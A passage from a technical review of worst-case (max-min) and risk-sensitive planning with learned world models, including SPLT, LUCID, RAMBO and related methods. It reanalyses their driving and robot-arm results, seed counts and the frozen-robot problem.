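The CVaR rows may also understate what CVaR can do. An average over the worst half of outcomes should be at least as cautious as an average over all of them, yet the 50% filter missed more unsafe states than the nominal one when the steering flipped. The CVaR filters have to learn a whole distribution of values, and they may have learned it less accurately.

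SPLT keeps one code for a whole future, but this version of worst-of-N takes a new worst case at every step. With steps of a twentieth of a second, it can plan for twenty unlucky flips in one second, which would happen by chance in about one second out of a million. This is correct under the test's definition of an unsafe state, which also assumes the worst disturbance at every step. A planner that held each imagined future fixed would probably flag fewer states and score worse on this test, even if it drove sensibly under random flips.

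Seo and Bajcsy then removed or altered parts of LUCID's set to see which mattered.

| Version of the set | Flips: safe flagged | Flips: unsafe missed | Position: safe flagged | Position: unsafe missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.7% | 4.6% | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| No out-of-distribution test | 38.1% | 0.1% | 75.9% | 0.0% |
| Half the KL threshold | 1.1% | 13.6% | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Twice the KL threshold | 12.6% | 2.2% | 73.3% | 0.7% |
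| Plain distance instead of KL | 79.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 25.0% |

With position disturbances, doubling the threshold made the filter reject almost three quarters of the safe states, and halving it made the filter miss more than a quarter of the unsafe ones. A designer who guessed the threshold could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

They also reversed the adversary to look for the best allowed future, which turns the method into a max-max rule. With flipping steering, the best case is a car whose steering never flips, so the right answer is known. The complete set came close to that answer. Without the out-of-distribution test, the filter missed 31.8% of the unsafe states, because the model predicted escapes from positions where none were possible. This check is useful for any learned model, because a model whose best futures are unrealistically good probably produces unreliable worst futures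 too.

### Robot arms

The second test used a simulated arm that tilts one block so that another slides off it onto a third. The sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness varied from run to run, and the robot observed only camera images and its own joint positions. Each filter supervised two controllers, for 2,000 runs per controller. One had learned from rewards, and the other was a diffusion policy that imitated successful runs.

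| Filter | Reward-trained: success | Reward-trained: failure | Diffusion: success | Diffusion: failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 54% | 55% | 42% |
| Nominal | 45% | 54% | 56% | 40% |
| Worst of 10 | 46% | 50% | 46% | 48% |
| CVaR 10% | 39% | 48% | 13% | 19% |
| LUCID without the out-of-distribution test | 0% | 43% | 0% | 11% |
| LUCID | 73% | 19% | 63% | 24% |

Worst-of-N hardly helped the first controller and made the second one worse. Without the out-of-distribution test, the adversary could make every action look dangerous, and the arm never completed the task.

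In another version, Seo and Bajcsy kept the physics fixed, so the only remaining sources of uncertainty were the model's errors and whatever the cameras couldn't show. Worst-of-N raised the diffusion controller's failure rate from 51% to 66%, while the nominal filter lowered it to 35% and LUCID to 25%. Because the physics wasn't random, most of the bad outcomes that worst-of-N found must have come from the model's errors and its uncertainty about the scene.

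LUCID's failure rate doesn't count runs in which its caution leaves the task unfinished. In replays of 100 successful human demonstrations under 20 physical settings, LUCID cut failures from 47% to 11% but raised the success rate only from 33% to 34%. Most of the runs it saved from failure ended without completing the task, probably in part because a fixed replay can't adjust after the filter intervenes.

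On the real robot with the egg, LUCID reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13% as a safety filter. Another experiment, sample-and-verify, comes closer to max-min planning. A pretrained robot policy proposed eight candidate sequences of 16 actions each, the world model imagined the outcome of each sequence, and the robot carried out the best one. Choosing by the adversary's imagined outcomes led to success in 14 of 20 trials, compared with 7 of 20 for the policy alone. Choosing by nominal outcomes brought no improvement. Without the out-of-distribution test, even safe candidates seemed to fail, so the planner had little basis for choosing. Seo and Bajcsy didn't include worst-of-N in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether a few sampled futures per candidate would have done as well.

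LUCID needs a model that gives explicit transition probabilities, which diffusion-based video models don't. Like SPLT, it also can't guard against an outcome its model never learned.

### The same checks for a list of codes

A builder could apply both of LUCID's checks to a planner with a short list of world codes. To look for missing dangers, the builder decodes every code along the recorded actions in each held-out recording and measures how far the closest decoded future is from what really happened. The recordings with the largest distances show which events no code represents.

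To look for impossible dangers, the builder scores how unfamiliar each decoded state is and sets a threshold using real held-out states. The planner can then leave a future that exceeds the threshold out of the minimum, provided the plan's other futures look normal. If all of a plan's futures look strange, the plan probably leads somewhere the recordings don't cover, and the planner should reject the plan rather than discard its futures.

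### Worst cases over models

The checks above test whether the outcomes of one model are plausible. Other methods plan for the worst of several models, which protects against model error rather than chance.

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas et al., 2020) presents an early example for driving, called Robust Imitative Planning. The method trains several networks on the same expert driving, and each network estimates how likely an expert would be to drive a given route in the present scene. The networks agree in familiar scenes but tend to disagree in unfamiliar ones. The planner scores each route by its lowest, average or highest log-likelihood across the networks and takes the destination into account.

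All the networks learned from an autopilot in one simulated town. Filos and colleagues then tested them on road layouts that the town didn't have. These are the rates of reaching the destination without an infraction:

| Score across networks | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network only | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Highest | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Average | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Lowest | 87% | 88% | 42% |

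Taking the maximum score did badly, particularly at roundabouts, where it was worse than using a single network. Neither the average nor the minimum was clearly better than the other. The minimum led by 3 points on turns and 4 at roundabouts but trailed by 10 on hills, with standard errors of 6 to 14 points. On recorded traffic in Boston, routes chosen by the minimum were slightly closer to what human drivers did, with a mean error of 3.29, compared with 3.39 for the average and 3.53 for the maximum.

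Filos and colleagues also point out that taking the minimum has a weakness similar to the problem of the impossible future. If one model scores every plan lower than the other models do, it determines every final score. They suggest CVaR across models as a softer alternative. In a variant of the method, the car signals a human driver to take over when the models disagree too much, and learns from what the driver does.

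### Training against an adversarial model

A handful of networks may all make the same mistake. RAMBO, the method of Rigter and colleagues, instead looks for the worst model in a continuous set:

max_π min_(T ∈ M) V(π, T), where M = { T : E_data[ TV(T_fit, T)² ] ≤ ξ }.

Here T_fit is the model that fits the recordings best, V is the average return of policy π in model T, and TV is the total variation distance. Training alternates between two steps:

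1. Improve the policy, using a mixture of recorded steps and short imagined runs that start from recorded states.
2. Adjust the model to lower the policy's value, while keeping it accurate on the recordings.

For the second step, they derive the gradient

E[ (r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)) × ∇ log T(s′, r | s, a) ],

where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s. The term in brackets is negative when a transition turned out worse than expected. Moving against the gradient makes such transitions more likely.

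The limit on M is an average over the recordings, so it doesn't constrain what the adversary predicts for actions that the recordings don't contain. The adversary can make the outcomes of those actions arbitrarily bad. This would be a fault in LUCID, but RAMBO relies on it to teach the policy to stay close to the data. Averaging also constrains rare actions too weakly. If a manoeuvre makes up one in a thousand recorded steps and ξ is 0.001, the adversary can use up the whole limit on that manoeuvre by making every outcome a crash.

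If the true model is in the set M, the worst-case value is a lower bound on the real average return. Like a robust Markov decision process, RAMBO averages over random outcomes, so a single unlucky run can still return less than this bound.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), Rigter's thesis, proposes extending RAMBO to images by perturbing the dynamics in a latent space, much as LUCID now does. It also suggests generating imagined worst-case trajectories for people to inspect, which is a direct way to check whether a planner is guarding against something impossible.

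Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that RAMBO is often too conservative. In their view the cause is the alternating training, in which the policy and the model each improve as though the other stood still. Their method, ROMBRL, treats the two as leader and follower. The policy moves first, and its gradient includes the way the worst model would change in response:

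dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (dφ*/dθ)ᵀ ∂J/∂φ.

J is the average return, θ is the policy's parameters, and φ* is the parameters of the worst allowed model. RAMBO uses only the first term. In ROMBRL's full version, training also adjusts the weight of the penalty that keeps the model close to the data, whereas RAMBO uses a weight fixed in advance.

ROMBRL limits the average KL divergence from the fitted model, but with the arguments in the opposite order from LUCID. For a finite list of outcomes, this reverses what the adversary can do. ROMBRL's adversary can add an outcome that the fitted model rules out, such as a crash, but it can't remove one to which the model gives some probability. Adding a 5% chance of a crash gives a divergence of only −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, while making a coin toss always come up tails gives an infinite divergence. LUCID's adversary can make an unlucky outcome certain but can't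 add one that the model rules out. ROMBRL's limit therefore suits protection against gaps in a model, and LUCID's protection against chance.

Chen, Xu and colleagues prove a bound on how far the policy falls short of a better one. Even with unlimited data, it allows a shortfall of

2√(C × ε) / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the KL limit and C, roughly speaking, measures how poorly the recordings cover the better policy. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and perfect coverage (C = 1), no return can exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.000025. It shows that a looser limit can cost more, but it is little help in choosing one.

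In the paper's experiments, ROMBRL had the best results on twelve simulated movement tasks with added noise and on three tasks of controlling a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor. Without noise, it matched the leading methods and did better than RAMBO.

A wider comparison, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging for this family. It tested 20 algorithms, including RAMBO and a version of ROMBRL, under 220 kinds of disturbance. On a normalised scale, robust methods as a group outscored standard ones by 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances and 5.1 under the most severe. Most of that gain came from methods that can practise in the environment, while the offline robust methods mostly scored close to the standard algorithms they build on. Chen, Hu and colleagues suggest that fixed recordings may cover too few of the disturbances, which would limit any method that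 has to keep its imagined models close to the data.

### One measure for both kinds of uncertainty

*One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022) takes a different approach from RAMBO. Its method, 1R2R, trains an ensemble of models and applies a single risk measure, such as CVaR, to the outcomes that the whole ensemble predicts. Those outcomes vary because of both environment randomness and model error, so risk aversion discourages both gambles and unfamiliar actions.

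A made-up example shows how chance and model disagreement merge. For a familiar gamble, all ten models predict a 10% chance of a −40 return and a 90% chance of 10. For an unfamiliar manoeuvre, nine models predict a return of 10 with certainty, and the tenth predicts −40 with certainty. CVaR at 10% gives both plans a score of −40. A designer has only one setting to choose, so they can't accept the familiar gamble while rejecting the unfamiliar manoeuvre.

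In *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chenreddy and Delage (2026) regard that kind of mixing as a defect. They study a popular method that trains many value networks and uses the lowest estimate for each action. They object that it needs a large ensemble and often confuses model error with randomness. It can also combine estimates from different networks into a worst case that no single network predicts. Suppose one network estimates the values of two actions as 10 and 0, and another estimates them as 0 and 10. A policy that picks each action half the time is worth 5 under either network's estimates, but taking the minimum for each action separately makes it worth 0. Chenreddy and Delage instead take the minimum over a compact set of complete value lists, usually an ellipsoid fitted to the estimates, so that the worst case reflects how the values vary together.

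### Averaging over models instead

*Reflect-then-Plan* (Jeong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes a Bayesian approach. It keeps a probability distribution over possible environments and updates it while the agent acts, instead of looking for a worst model. An encoder takes in what has happened so far and outputs a distribution over a latent variable m, which represents the environment's dynamics. The planner draws up to 16 values of m, finds a good action sequence for each, and averages these sequences. An implausible model therefore has little influence, because the planner rarely draws it and no single model can rule out a plan.

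Jeong and colleagues used Reflect-then-Plan to improve policies from five offline methods on 15 datasets. It raised their scores by 11.6% on average, compared with 5.3% for LOOP, an earlier planner that subtracts a penalty where its models' predictions differ. The advantage was larger in some unfamiliar situations. When a simulated two-legged walker started from states outside its training data, the score of one policy fell from 109 to 65. LOOP raised it to 86 and Reflect-then-Plan to 93. On a steep slope that a simulated runner had never encountered, the average return was 2,123 for the policy alone, 3,245 with LOOP and 6,238 with Reflect-then-Plan.

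These results don't show that averaging can replace pessimism. Most of the policies were already conservative, and Jeong and colleagues keep LOOP's penalty for disagreement in their own planner. They didn't compare it with RAMBO or with a minimum over models.

The planner can also favor an action because of lucky samples. For each m, it weights every imagined action sequence by exp(κ × return), where κ is a positive constant and the return comes from a sampled run, so lucky runs count for more. In the five-state example, a1 returns 10 or −10 and a2 returns 6 or 4. With κ = 1 and an equal number of samples of each outcome, a1 would get about 98% of the weight, although its average return is 0. The benchmark tasks are mainly deterministic, so they wouldn't reveal this bias. Averaging over models accounts for uncertainty about which model is right, but it doesn't remove the bias towards lucky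 outcomes within each model.

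## What the original experiments show

Villaflor and colleagues tested SPLT on three driving tasks with traffic that the planner can't fully predict, and on a group of D4RL walking and running tasks. Almost nothing in the D4RL tasks happens by chance, so guarding against unlucky outcomes should bring no benefit there. The researchers compared SPLT with Decision Transformer, Trajectory Transformer and plain imitation of the recordings, and in the city-driving tests also with IQL (implicit Q-learning), a value-based offline method.

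### Following a car that may brake

The smallest test is the car problem from the start of this report. The follower sets off at 7.5 to 10 metres per second, with the lead car 10 to 20 metres ahead at the same speed. Villaflor and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds and ran each trained model 100 times. SPLT used 8 plans and 4 futures.

The last column below adds 100 back for every crash, which leaves the average distance in metres.

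| Planner | Return | Runs without a crash | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPLT, max-min rule | 78.5 | 100% | 78.5 |
| Decision Transformer, asked for the best controller's average | 68.9 | 100% | 68.9 |
| Trajectory Transformer, looser search | 67.3 | 91.7% | 75.6 |
| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 58.8 | 100% | 58.8 |
| Imitation | 58.0 | 100% | 58.0 |
| SPLT, max-max rule | 46.6 | 69% | 77.6 |
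| Decision Transformer, asked for the maximum | 28.5 | 50% | 78.5 |

The best controller used to record the data averaged 78.6, so SPLT picked out the best driving style from a mixed set of recordings. Imitation learning on the same recordings scored 20 points lower.

When Villaflor and colleagues requested the highest return in the data from Decision Transformer, it crashed every time the lead car braked. It never crashed when they requested the best controller's average return, but it didn't make full use of a clear road. Tuning the request by hand raised the return to 73.4, but they found the best request quite arbitrary and expect it to be very hard to guess in a more complex setting.

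The two SPLT rows use the same trained models and differ only in the rule. Under the max-max rule, the planner crashed in 31% of runs, or about three in five of those where the lead car braked. It probably avoided crashing in the other braking runs because it recalculates its table at every step, and the table no longer includes the lucky future once the lead car is visibly slowing down.

The max-max version also scored lower than Trajectory Transformer with either search setting, so splitting the model in two does not by itself prevent optimism. It may even make optimism more likely, because the planner checks every plan against every future, including a lucky one that a narrow beam search would have dropped.

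This test is good evidence against the max-max rule, but much weaker evidence on whether to use the minimum or the average. Decision Transformer, when conditioned on the maximum return, covered 78.5 metres on average, the same as SPLT. Rushing gained no distance overall because a crash ends the run. Any crash penalty above zero, not just 100, would make this kind of rushing worse on average than SPLT's driving, so a planner with accurate models and the mean rule would also reject it.

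### City driving in CARLA

CARLA is an open-source simulator of urban driving, with traffic lights, pedestrians and other cars. Researchers use it because a planner can crash without hurting anyone and they can repeat the same route many times. Its traffic isn't very lifelike. Villaflor found that the other cars ignored the planner's car until it entered their lane, and then often braked abruptly even with plenty of room. A world model trained on CARLA recordings learns to predict that behaviour.

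NoCrash, the easier of the two CARLA tests, asks the car to reach a destination in a suburban town with dense traffic. Autopilots with different degrees of aggressiveness recorded about 300,000 steps in one town, and the test took place in another. The planner saw six numbers:

- its heading error
- its distance from the lane centre
- its speed
- the distance to the car ahead
- that car's speed
- the distance to the next red light

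All six came straight from the simulator, so the test leaves out the problem of recognising objects in camera images.

SPLT succeeded in 96.3% of drives, imitation in 95.3%, Trajectory Transformer in 89.0% and IQL in 99.0%. Each method drove 25 routes four times with each of three seeds, for a total of 300 drives, and they failed 11, 14, 33 and 3 times respectively. SPLT's lead over imitation is three drives, or 1 percentage point, and the standard error of that difference would be 1.6 points even if all 300 drives were independent. SPLT's lead over Trajectory Transformer is much harder to attribute to chance, and it fits the explanation that Trajectory Transformer's beam search chose plans that depended on favorable outcomes.

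Villaflor's thesis reports the test again with different figures and without IQL. SPLT's success rate rose to 99.7% (one failure instead of eleven) and imitation's to 97.7%, while Trajectory Transformer's fell to 87.0%. The change in SPLT's result between the two versions is larger than its lead over imitation in either.

The thesis also reports average speeds, which show that SPLT's safety did not come from driving slowly. SPLT averaged 2.79 metres per second, compared with 2.74 for imitation and 2.75 for the best autopilot. But that autopilot completed every drive, so the recordings already contained a driving style that was safe and about as fast as SPLT's. The planner only had to find that style, and a cautious planner gives up little in a test like that. Decision Transformer with a hand-tuned request was faster, at 2.96, and succeeded in 96.0% of drives.

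### The driving score

The CARLA Leaderboard is harder. Its routes include motorways as well as city streets, and they require lane changes, merges and negotiations at junctions. It also grades the driving instead of only counting successes. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, the score for route i is

R_i × P_i,

where R_i is the percentage of the route that the car completes and P_i is an infraction penalty. The penalty starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a fixed factor:

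| Infraction | Factor |
|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.60 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 |

A car that completes 90% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 90 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 37.8. The final score is the average over all routes. It cannot exceed the average route completion, because no penalty is above 1.

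Under this formula, a car can score higher by stopping partway than by finishing the route. Suppose a car hits other vehicles at random, five times per full route on average. After a fraction x of the route, its expected score is 100x × e^(−2x). This score peaks at 18.4 halfway through the route and falls to 13.5 by the end.

CARLA reported in 2025 that participants had discovered this, and changed the formula. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* the penalty is

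P_i = 1 / (1 + Σ c_j n_j),

where n_j counts the infractions of type j and c_j is their weight, for instance 0.7 for hitting a vehicle. If infractions accumulate in proportion to distance, the score now always rises as the car drives on. The new version also penalises a car for driving much slower than the traffic around it. SPLT's tests predate both changes, so they were more lenient towards a planner that stops.

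### Results on the Leaderboard

Villaflor and colleagues recorded about 1.2 million steps from a single autopilot. They added eight numbers to the planner's input: the distance and speed of the nearest vehicle in each of the four diagonal directions. SPLT scored 68.5, Decision Transformer with a hand-tuned target return 70.4, IQL 66.5, and Trajectory Transformer 55.7.

The figures in the thesis again differ. All are lower, and SPLT and the tuned Decision Transformer have swapped ranks. The ± figures are standard deviations across three seeds.

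| Planner | Driving score | Route completion |
|---|---|---|
| SPLT | 52.4 ± 5.8 | 90.6% |
| Decision Transformer, hand-tuned | 51.0 ± 12.5 | 84.1% |
| Imitation | 46.4 ± 6.9 | 91.0% |
| Trajectory Transformer | 42.3 ± 11.7 | 66.4% |
| Decision Transformer, asked for the maximum | 41.8 ± 4.8 | 73.6% |
| The autopilot that recorded the data | 84.6 ± 1.5 | 99.6% |

Dividing a driving score by the route completion gives a rough average penalty factor, which is 0.58 for SPLT and 0.64 for Trajectory Transformer. SPLT therefore outscored Trajectory Transformer by getting further along the routes, despite heavier penalties. A car that drives further has more chances to do something wrong, which partly explains the difference in penalties. Still, one might have expected a rule built to avoid danger to incur lighter penalties.

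The autopilot scored more than 30 points higher than every learned planner. Villaflor traces many of SPLT's failures to vehicles coming from the side or from behind in another lane. In one example, the car starts to change lanes and collides with a faster car approaching in the new lane. With so few numbers as input, SPLT could hardly have anticipated the other car.

### Robots without chance events

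On the D4RL tasks, where an expert scores 100, SPLT averaged 72.9 and Trajectory Transformer 78.9. SPLT fell furthest behind on the medium-replay datasets, which contain all the experience an agent collected while training from scratch to a middling level of performance.

The six-point loss may come from planning cautiously in an environment with little real risk. The robots' movements are nearly deterministic, so differences between the sampled futures of a single plan are mostly model error, and taking the minimum penalises the plan for them.

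But SPLT also generates plans differently from Trajectory Transformer. In these tasks it considered 16 plans and 2 futures. Each plan keeps to one recorded style until the horizon, while Trajectory Transformer can combine different actions at every step. That restriction probably hurts most on medium-replay data, where the recordings contain far more than 16 ways of moving.

Leakage into the world code may add to the problem, because in medium-replay data the remaining return depends heavily on whether the recorded program was a beginner or a competent walker at the time. One of the two "futures" could then represent a beginner taking over, and the minimum would guard against incompetence that the planner doesn't have. Any resulting harm from the max-min rule would come from a badly learned code, not from caution about real events.

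The six-point difference therefore doesn't measure how much max-min planning lowers the score. The true reduction could be larger, since SPLT's models may have advantages that offset part of it.

### What three seeds can settle

Three seeds are few for results that vary as much as the Leaderboard scores do. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the 95% confidence interval extended about 40% of the mean to either side with three seeds and 22% with five. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with twenty, because the first few runs happened to give similar results. A small spread across three seeds therefore does not guarantee a reliable result.

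*What Broke & Why* (2026) treats the same problem for language models trained by reinforcement learning, using a standard formula. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

n = 15.7 × σ² / Δ²

seeds, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. With a σ of 5 percentage points, a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds and a 2-point gain takes 99.

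The formula gives 14 seeds per method for the 10-point gap between SPLT and Trajectory Transformer in the thesis's Leaderboard results. The 2022 paper's 1.9-point gap between SPLT and the tuned Decision Transformer would take about 150 seeds per method, even if both methods varied as little as SPLT did in the thesis. So these results don't show that either planner is better than the other. The car-following results are much more conclusive, because SPLT's return varied by only 0.2 between seeds and the gaps between SPLT and the other planners are at least 5 points.

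Tuning also complicates the comparisons, because an offline learner isn't supposed to try out settings in the environment. Villaflor and colleagues are right that the hand-tuned Decision Transformer had this advantage, but they searched over SPLT's settings too. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes unreported trials of this kind as a known problem, and cites work by Kurenkov and Kolesnikov on how each algorithm's performance changes with the number of trials. A fair comparison would give every method the same number of trials and report that number.

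### The comparison that is missing

SPLT differs from Trajectory Transformer mainly in modelling the agent's behaviour separately from the world's response and in scoring each plan by its worst future. None of the four tests uses SPLT's models but scores plans by their average over futures. The improvement over Trajectory Transformer could therefore come mostly from the separate models, and any scoring rule except taking the best future might do about as well.

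Villaflor's later planner uses the mean, but its results don't settle this. On Longest6, a set of 36 long CARLA routes with dense traffic, it scored 51.0, compared with 44.6 for the autopilot that recorded its data. SPLT had done far worse than its own autopilot. The later planner also has a different model, much more detailed traffic information and a hand-written reward, and its autopilot drove at the speed limit, which made the routes harder. Any of these differences could explain the change.

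The missing experiment would be fairly cheap. The public code, *SPLT transformer*, covers car-following, NoCrash and D4RL, and the rule only comes into play after training. It could go like this:

1. Train SPLT's two models as before, with more seeds, and save them.
2. Train a small extra network to predict the probability of each world code, which the mean rule and CVaR need.
3. Drive the same test runs with each saved model under the minimum, the mean, a CVaR in between and the maximum.
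4. Train a model with one code for plan and future together, and score each code by its average return. Comparing it with the split models under the mean rule shows what the separation contributes.
5. For each version, report the average return, the crash rate and the average of the worst 5% of runs.

Every rule runs on the same saved models, so the experimenter can compare the rules seed by seed. A seed that produces a poor model lowers all the scores together, and this effect mostly cancels out in the differences between rules. Comparing rules this way could require far fewer seeds than comparing separately trained methods.

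The experiment also needs a task on which the rules lead to different choices, and car-following in its present form isn't one. Suppose rushing returns 99 when the lead car speeds away and −42 when it brakes, which fits the published average of 28.5. Suppose also that SPLT's average of 78.5 consists of 95 on clear runs and 62 on braking runs, a split invented for this example. With a penalty of 100, rushing has the higher average return only if the lead car brakes in fewer than 4% of runs. The world model might not learn such a rare event.

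A lower penalty avoids that difficulty. If the lead car brakes in 10% of runs and the crash penalty is 10, rushing has an average return of 93.9 and SPLT's driving has 91.7. The mean rule should then rush and the max-min rule should hang back, and braking would still be common enough for a code to represent it. The experimenter would have to record new data at the new braking rate, but the simulator is simple. Testing several braking rates and penalties would show how much average return the max-min rule loses for each crash it prevents.

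The same experiment on D4RL would help explain why SPLT scores six points below Trajectory Transformer. If switching from the minimum to the mean closes the gap, the rule was responsible. If the score hardly changes, the small set of plans is the more likely cause, and a less cautious rule wouldn't help.

The closest thing to an outside check so far is *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2023), which retested SPLT in CARLA. SPLT had the best infraction score of all the learned planners but often failed to move.

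## When the cautious planner stands still

SPLT's failure to move in that retest is an example of an older robotics issue, the frozen robot problem. In 2010, Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described how a robot crossing a crowd can stop or make needless detours because its planner rates every path forward as unsafe, although a usable path normally exists. Such caution hurts performance in benign situations, where the accident the planner guards against would not have happened.

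### Why robots freeze in crowds

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, examines the usual explanation for why robots freeze in crowds, which is that predictions become too vague. A simple prediction method assumes that people keep walking at their present velocity, apart from random accelerations, so the region where a person might be grows with time. If a pedestrian's speed is uncertain by 0.3 metres per second, their position in five seconds is uncertain by 1.5 metres, and the stretch of floor with a 95% chance of containing them is about 6 metres long. According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), such cautious predictions together block every movement open to the robot.

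Better predictions help in sparse crowds, but Trautman shows that even perfect ones don't solve the problem. Suppose the robot knows the exact path z_i that each of n people will take. The cost of its best route is

J(n) = min over routes of c(route, z_1, …, z_n),

where c adds up the length of the route and the penalties for collisions. The floor area is fixed and each extra person occupies some of it, so J(n) can only rise. In a dense enough crowd, every route forward costs more than standing still. Uncertainty makes this worse by spreading each person over more of the floor. With uncertain paths, Trautman's planner minimises the average cost, so the mean rule can freeze a robot too.

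This planner doesn't account for people making room for each other. When a group walks shoulder to shoulder towards the robot, the planner treats them as impassable, although they would part to let it through. In one cafeteria example, a robot that didn't account for this took such an evasive route that it hit a wall.

Trautman's remedy is to predict everyone's path jointly, including the robot's. The model starts with a separate prediction for each path. It then multiplies the probability of every combination of paths by a factor for each pair of individuals at each time step,

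1 − α exp(−d² / (2h²)),

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α sets the strength of the effect. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when two paths meet, 0.40 at distance h and 0.99 at three times that distance. Combinations in which people walk into each other become very unlikely, and the remaining paths bend around one another.

Trautman tested the method in 488 runs in a university cafeteria. At densities near one person per square metre, the best version did about as well as a human operating the robot remotely. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

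A robot can also expect too much cooperation. Trautman rejects a model in which people give way to whatever the robot does, because the robot would become aggressive and possibly dangerous. It would again be counting on luck, since it would depend on everyone else giving way. In the joint model, evidence that a particular person isn't yielding eventually outweighs the expectation that they will.

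### What the minimum adds

The max-min rule makes freezing more likely because a moving plan has to survive every imagined future. Suppose a robot can choose among four ways of moving forward or can wait. In any one future, each of n people has a 1% chance of stepping into the path of a given plan. If the planner draws N futures for each plan, the plan survives all of them with probability 0.99^(nN). The robot freezes if all four plans fail, which has probability

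(1 − 0.99^(nN))⁴.

With 5 people and 8 futures, this is 1.2%. It rises to 41% with either 20 people and 8 futures or 5 people and 32 futures, and to 99% with 20 people and 32 futures. Sampling more futures therefore has the same effect here as adding people to the room. Under the mean rule, sampling more futures only makes the estimated risk more accurate.

Modelling cooperation is also a less effective remedy when the planner takes the minimum. Suppose a car wants to merge, and the driver behind the gap yields in 90% of sampled futures. Merging returns 60 if the driver yields and −20 otherwise, while waiting returns 10. Under the mean rule, the car merges because merging returns 52 on average. Under the max-min rule, it waits because the worst return from merging is −20. The car would merge under this rule only if the driver yielded in every sampled future.

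The max-min planner would move if it had a better plan to choose from. A third plan might be to edge towards the gap and pull back if the other driver doesn't slow down. This would return 55 if the driver slows down and 12 if not. Its worst case is better than waiting, so the planner would select it. But SPLT learns its plans by imitation, so it can find this one only if the recorded drivers did something similar and one of its policy codes represents it.

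### SPLT in the retest

Li and colleagues tested SPLT and other planners on two CARLA towns, one from the training data and one new, with three seeds each. Each cell gives the result for the training town first, then the new town. A higher infraction score means fewer or milder infractions.

| Planner | Route completion | Success rate | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPLT | 36.7% / 48.2% | 30.1% / 39.5% | 73.9 / 70.7 |
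| Imitation | 79.7% / 77.1% | 37.9% / 36.3% | 54.5 / 47.0 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 78.4% / 77.0% | 45.9% / 52.0% | 63.6 / 56.0 |
| UNREST, their own method | 83.8% / 90.0% | 54.5% / 57.5% | 70.2 / 62.9 |
| Autopilot that recorded the data | 84.2% / 95.8% | 65.4% / 68.6% | 82.8 / 77.5 |

SPLT had the best infraction score of the learned planners in both towns and by far the lowest route completion. Li and colleagues attribute this to overly cautious planning that made the car stand still in many scenes.

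The figures fit that explanation, since SPLT mostly either finished a route or barely started it. If successful runs cover the whole route, SPLT's successes in the training town account for 30.1 of its 36.7 percentage points of average route completion. The other 70% of its runs then covered about 9% of their routes on average. By the same calculation, Trajectory Transformer's unsuccessful runs covered about 60%.

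A stationary car also has fewer chances to commit infractions, which inflates its infraction score. If infractions build up evenly with distance, a car with penalty factor P after a fraction R of the route would have a factor of P^(1/R) by the end. That gives SPLT 0.44 in the training town and 0.49 in the new one, compared with 0.47 and 0.38 for imitation and 0.66 and 0.60 for UNREST. The calculation is rough because it uses averages over routes, but it suggests that SPLT's good infraction score came largely from driving less.

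### An impossible driving score

The retest also reports driving scores for SPLT of 57.8 in the training town and 56.4 in the new one. The official CARLA driving score multiplies route completion by a penalty of at most 1, so these scores could not exceed SPLT's route completion, which was 36.7 in the training town and 48.2 in the new one. One variant of UNREST has the same problem, with a driving score of 62.1 and a route completion of 43.8.

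Li and colleagues say that the driving score accounts for efficiency, safety and comfort, but they give no formula. They may have calculated it differently, or one of the columns may contain an error. SPLT's reported score ranks it second among the eleven learned planners in the new town. If its score were at most 48.2 and the others were unchanged, it would rank eighth at best. In the training town, it would rank last instead of third.

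The evidence that SPLT stood still is stronger, because it doesn't depend on the driving score. In the training town, SPLT had the lowest route completion, success rate and average reward per step of any learned planner. In the new town, its route completion and reward per step were again the lowest, although it succeeded slightly more often than imitation.

### Why the two studies disagree

In 2022, Villaflor and colleagues wrote that the max-min rule makes SPLT opportunistic in safe situations and cautious in dangerous ones. In their own Leaderboard test, SPLT completed 94.6% of the routes. Several differences between the studies could explain the contrast, but no experiment has tested them separately.

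The most important factor may be whether the planner can detect that it is safe. In the car-following problem, the danger ends once the lead car has passed the point where it would have had to brake. All the world codes should then decode to a clear road, so even the worst case is good. In dense traffic, that moment may never come, because new vehicles keep arriving.

Li and colleagues also made the traffic in their recordings hard to predict by giving the other vehicles different speeds and fields of view, which produced aggressive and cautious drivers that the planner couldn't tell apart. Both studies used a little over a million steps of data, but the retest probably gave SPLT more bad outcomes to learn. If one world code represents an aggressive driver, taking the minimum will tend to select that code at every junction.

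The codes also had to represent more information in the retest. The planner's input was 37 numbers, including some that described the vehicles on all four sides and any pedestrian ahead, compared with 14 in the 2022 Leaderboard test. Li and colleagues used the default settings from SPLT's public code, while Villaflor and colleagues had tuned theirs. A poor choice of β or the number of codes could produce implausible futures, which also make a max-min planner too cautious.

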